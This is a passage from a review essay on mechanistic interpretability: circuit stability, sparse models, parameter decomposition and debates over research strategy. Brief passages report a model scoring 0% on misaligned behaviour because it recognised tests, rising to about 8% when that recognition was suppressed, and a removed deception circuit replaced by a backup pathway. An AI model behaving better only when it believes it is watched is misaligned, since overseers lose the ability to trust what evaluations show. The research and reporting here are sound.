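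To check whether the steps had changed, Tigges and colleagues scored three connections in the circuit. For example, they measured how much the answer depended on the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers, then divided this by how much it depended on the influence of all earlier heads. If blocking the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers lowered the logit difference by 1.2, and blocking that of all earlier heads lowered it by 2.0, the score would be 60%. The scores were generally above 50% and didn't shift sharply when heads changed roles.

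A score of 60% leaves 40% of the effect to other heads, so the steps are stable but incomplete. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability on only one simple task in one family of models, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

Later work supports parts of this view. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the ranking of layers by importance tends to persist during training while the sizes of their effects change. It measured importance by skipping whole layers, which can't show which algorithm the model uses. Li and Subramani found that the components in OLMo-2-1B's circuits were most consistent across prompts within the first 32 billion tokens of training and became less consistent afterwards. They did not test whether the steps of the computation stayed the same.

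The evidence is weaker across model families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared four tasks in three models with about a billion parameters. For IOI, the most important group of heads was the previous token heads in Pythia, the S-inhibition heads in OLMo and the name movers in OLMoE. Researchers therefore can't assume that the most important part in one model will be the most important in another. The algorithms could still be the same, because ablating the same step can do more damage in one model than in another, for instance if only one has backups.

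The target would fail if the steps themselves changed. Suppose researchers can flip the model's answer at one checkpoint by altering its record of which name is repeated. If the same change has no effect at a later checkpoint where the model still does the task, the model no longer uses that step.

The steps can also be described so loosely that they fit any task. "Detect a repeat and use it to choose what to copy" covers both IOI and the colour task, but it leaves out that the IOI circuit excludes the wrong answer while the colour circuit points to the right one.

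### A family of circuits for each task

Another option is to look for a few circuits per task instead of one, each covering a recognisable group of prompts. This is consistent with circuits failing to transfer between versions of a task, and with the two groups of agreement sentences that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

The circuits in a family can share parts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give an instruction with prompts that give examples. On average, 73% of the heads that represent a given task were the same for both kinds of prompt, and these heads produced the same outputs. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied models' tendency to reuse what appeared earlier in the prompt. Searches based on different relations between words found different sets of heads, but these sets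 repeatedly included a shared component that also worked for other relations.

A family of circuits would be unnecessary if its circuits were interchangeable, as they were for rare and common words in the study by Makou and colleagues. It would be useless if nearly every new wording needed another circuit. To check for the second problem, researchers could keep adding new wordings and count the circuits that fail to transfer to or from any earlier one. If the family is useful, the count should level off, and researchers should be able to predict which circuit a new prompt will use.

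One result suggests that some tasks don't divide neatly into groups. When Rai and colleagues asked Qwen about lists of eight objects in boxes, the edge overlap between circuits for neighbouring positions was 0.60–0.76. Overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions, and transfer weakened in the same way. Any boundary between groups of positions would be somewhat arbitrary, so describing how the circuit changes along the list might be more useful than describing a family of separate circuits.

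### A reusable subspace or neuron cluster

Researchers could also keep the idea of reusable parts but stop expecting each part to be a single neuron or head. A part could be a group of neurons, or a few directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information.

Feucht and colleagues found the clearest example of shared building blocks in Llama-3.1-8B, where 28 neurons help to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons keep much the same roles in the three calendar and clock tasks. Neuron 8409, for instance, responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June". The groups of neurons for different periods write in directions at right angles to each other, so each group can contribute its part of the sum without interfering with the others.

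This target answers the worry that heuristic neurons are too narrow, because many narrow neurons can together form one part that does a general job. It also fits Li and Subramani's finding that unrelated tasks share almost no important neurons. Addition was the only arithmetic task among the six they studied, so they wouldn't have seen a cluster shared by several kinds of addition.

Two results would count against a proposed cluster. If copying its activity from one task to another failed to carry over the sum, the tasks would not share a representation of the sum. If removing the cluster harmed tasks without arithmetic as much as tasks with it, the cluster's function would not be addition. On the hours question about a flight, the 28 neurons mattered no more than the rest of their layer, which already suggests that this cluster is not the main contributor on every task.

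Even a successful cluster is only one item on the list, and nobody knows how many it would take to explain much of what a language model does.

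## How interpretability researchers have changed what they study

Some researchers now train models that should be easier to interpret, and some divide the weights of ordinary models into new kinds of parts. Others have given up on explaining whole models, or think the attempt was always a mistake. Heuristics, shifting circuits and self-repair are only some of the reasons for these changes, and often not the main ones.

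### Training models with few connections

Barez and colleagues describe an early attempt to train a more readable model by having strongly active neurons suppress the others in their layer. More neurons had a clear meaning as a result, but the suppressed neurons still mixed many features, and a later normalisation step could amplify them again.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025), OpenAI researchers instead made the whole network sparse. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They mainly wanted to address superposition, not heuristics or self-repair. They also worried that circuits built from learned features partly reflect the method used to learn them.

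Researchers tested sparse and ordinary language models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when everything else was mean-ablated. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit with only nine connections determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. Early in the model, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the string.

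Another circuit, which sparse training made easy to see, uses a shortcut to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over earlier tokens and checks whether the average is above a threshold. In an invented example, two opening brackets among ten tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. But two brackets among 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The real model made this mistake, even before pruning. Gao and colleagues also caused an error by putting a comment with an unmatched bracket before a flat list.

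Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. When Wu and colleagues tested sparse training, it failed to merge the circuits for different templates.

The researchers therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two with "bridges", which translate activations from one model to the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change through a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon.

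### Circuits that the search creates

A researcher who repeated the work on simple English stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the search could also find a circuit for a nonsense task. The original task is to continue with "he" after a man's name and "she" after a woman's. The researcher changed the required answers to "is" and "when", and a circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons and similar small units) gave them more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar score. Nothing should lead the full model to give the nonsense answers, so the search must have created the mechanism by choosing what to remove.

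Another test used sentences about a man and a woman, where the model must choose the pronoun for the first person. A circuit can do this by using the first name or by avoiding the pronoun that fits the second. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 found a circuit that reached the target score, but many of these circuits failed completely when both people were men or both were women. The full model gave the right pronoun a probability of about 81% in those cases, so it can't have relied on the same method as the failed circuits.

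These results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training. The replication also used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues used. The researcher later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. The bracket circuit is better supported than the 16-fold difference in circuit size, because the circuit predicted mistakes in the unpruned model, while the size difference depends on the search in both kinds of model.

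### Dividing the weights

Other researchers keep ordinary models but split their weights into parts and study those. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) say the parts should add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

The researchers changed what they study mainly because neurons, heads and layers often don't correspond to single computations, which Sharkey and colleagues had also listed among the field's open problems. The researchers were dissatisfied with sparse autoencoders too. One researcher at Goodfire, the company where several of them now work, complained that such methods reveal more about the structure of the data than about the computation.

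Their first method was too expensive and too sensitive to its settings, as Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey acknowledged in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which introduced a replacement. Methods of this kind recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including mechanisms in superposition and ones that did not line up with neurons or heads. In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version to a complete language model, though a tiny one with four layers and 67 million parameters. It works as follows:

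1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …. Each of these weight components reads one direction (v) and writes one direction (u).
2. For every token, train a second network to estimate how necessary each component is, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential).
3. Remove the unnecessary components in different combinations, wholly or partly, and train the components so that the model's output stays the same.
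4. Penalise the number of necessary components, so that the model uses few of them at a time.

In the third version, step 3 includes an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of removals. Suppose component A adds 3 to a logit and component B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so ordinary pruning can discard both. The adversary can remove A alone, which lowers the logit by 3, so the method has to keep both.

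This method should help with components that oppose each other, which Patrawala and colleagues found to be common. It helps less with backup components, because it can still keep either of two interchangeable components and discard the other.

### Closing a bracket with 14 components or 158

The small language model used about 10,000 weight components in total and needed an average of 205 for each token. In the attention layers, one component usually spanned several heads, which supports the suspicion that heads are often the wrong unit of analysis. The decomposition loses some of the model's ability. With only the necessary components, the model predicted text about as well as the original had 8–12% of the way through its training.

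Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for the components that close a bracket. After "< u , v", the original model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Ordinary pruning found a circuit of 14 components that predicted ">" correctly, but the circuit failed completely when an adversary chose which of the other components to remove. Pruning against an adversary left 158 components.

A further test shows how misleading ordinary pruning can be. When the researchers removed the layer-1 attention outputs that carry information about "<", the original model's probability for ">" fell to 0.015. They also removed these outputs from the 158-component circuit. When they removed everything outside the circuit together, the probability stayed at almost 1, as if those outputs didn't matter. When an adversary chose what to remove outside the circuit, the probability fell to 0.021.

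In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say this casts doubt on the circuits found by most other methods. But 158 isn't necessarily the true size either. The decomposition held up fairly well against 20 steps of adversarial search but broke down at 160 steps. The researchers don't think a good explanation should survive every possible attack.

The 158 components don't look much like a short algorithm. In layer 1 alone, eight components read information from "<". Some respond mainly to angle brackets, one to opening brackets in general, and others to a wider range of punctuation. This overlap resembles the arithmetic heuristics, but it is in the weights rather than the neurons. Changing the unit of analysis made the attention layers easier to describe but did not reveal a simple procedure.

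The components have been useful for editing, though. The researchers changed one component's output so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. In a follow-up experiment, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, adjusting a single number destroyed a 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German.

The researchers consider the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. One reader of their post doubted this because the method seems to depend on components that matter for only a few tokens. Mechanisms for deception or planning might be active much more often, especially in a model trained to act as an agent.

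### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse engineer models completely. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and judge its methods by whether they helped with those problems. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had already lost hope of fully understanding a model. In an interview with Wiblin recorded that July, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he blamed "all kinds of complexities and messiness".

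The team gave self-repair as one reason for its new approach, saying that it prevents researchers from getting clean information from interventions. That would be a weak reason by itself, because Rushing and Nanda had argued that self-repair is unlikely to hide the most important components. The team also cited superposition, the cost of interpretable-by-design models, and the complexity of agents that reason at length and use tools. It wanted its work to bring benefits within about ten years, and gave particular weight to the possibility that human-level AI would arrive in two to five years. But it considered the new approach's usefulness the strongest argument for it.

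Weak results from sparse autoencoders were another major reason for the change. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. It had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

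The team's main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, which worked at least as well as using sparse autoencoders, and they didn't need to know which circuit recognised the tests.

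Critics worry that the pragmatic approach will leave important questions unanswered. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can predict how a major scientific discovery will be used, citing Newton and Darwin as examples. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers reward only methods that beat simpler alternatives, work that produces understanding may not survive.

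Barez and colleagues contrast the pragmatic approach with the "ambitious" one. Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse study, defended the ambitious approach in the same year, arguing that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures. Gao proposed starting with loose tests of an explanation and making them stricter as methods improve. The pruning results show a danger in this plan, since a circuit can pass a loose test even if the model doesn't use it. DeepMind's team wants some ambitious work to continue, but regards full reverse engineering as one bet among several, all of which should have to show practical results.

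### The case against starting from small parts

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the strategy of working upwards from neurons and circuits. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, as systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts. Scientists usually study such systems through larger patterns, as meteorologists do instead of tracing every molecule.

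Some researchers argue that a short explanation of a large model's behaviour must leave things out. The model's weights fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain its behaviour, a much smaller program should be able to do the same job. Short explanations will tend to omit unusual cases, which no simple rule covers and where safety problems often arise.

This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but it is weaker against explanations of single mechanisms, because a model too large to summarise can still contain parts that researchers can describe briefly. The carry rule for binary addition, for example, fits in one sentence. The point about unusual cases applies to these parts too, as the bracket-counting circuit shows.

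Hendrycks and Hiscott also use some of the evidence from this debate about circuits. They cite the Chinchilla study, which took months and found components that performed worse when the format changed slightly. They suggest that sparse autoencoders may fail because concepts are spread too widely, or because models don't use neat human concepts at all. They also argue that researchers can't learn much from single components, since models often behave similarly when whole layers are removed. But models could also behave this way if several layers do the same interpretable job, as the backup name movers seem to do.

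Their alternative is representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor or steer a model. The Sonnet 4.5 result supports this approach, because the researchers steered the model without knowing its circuits. But these patterns can be unstable too. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions found with one dataset often work less well on related tasks.

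The essay's claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is stronger than the assessment DeepMind's team gave seven months later, when it reported genuine but partial progress. After that announcement, a commenter who linked to the essay called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view of what is inside a network. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. Their argument is a reason to keep looking for such explanations, but it doesn't establish how long they are.

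### What the field lists as unsolved

Researchers who still work on mechanisms acknowledge many of these problems. Barez and colleagues' November 2026 survey attributes the difficulty of finding necessary and sufficient circuits to distributed representations and redundant pathways. It also treats redundancy as a safety risk. In its example, developers are reported to have completely removed a model's circuit for deception, but a backup pathway has emerged since the removal.

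The survey therefore recommends narrower claims. Researchers should say that they found no deception circuit among, for example, the 10% of components with the highest scores, rather than that the model has none. They should also test the model's behaviour separately and say how much of the model they examined.

Even a careful explanation can turn out to be incomplete. The survey gives the example of small networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical problems that includes modular addition. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023, a second proposed a different explanation in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. If this can happen with networks built for a single mathematical task, researchers should expect it with language models too.

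Hu and colleagues, also writing in November 2026, want researchers to ask separately whether a component matters and what it does, two questions that ablation studies often combine. They borrow a method from neuroscience, where researchers studied an area on both sides of the mouse brain that helps plan movements. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the planning period ended. This suggests that each side can maintain the plan and help restore the other.

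Researchers could use the same approach to treat self-repair as evidence about how a model is organised, rather than as a nuisance. They would predict how the parts depend on each other, then remove them separately and together to test the prediction. Gong and colleagues' method of ablating heads twice is a step in this direction, although it finds backups without showing exactly what they compute.
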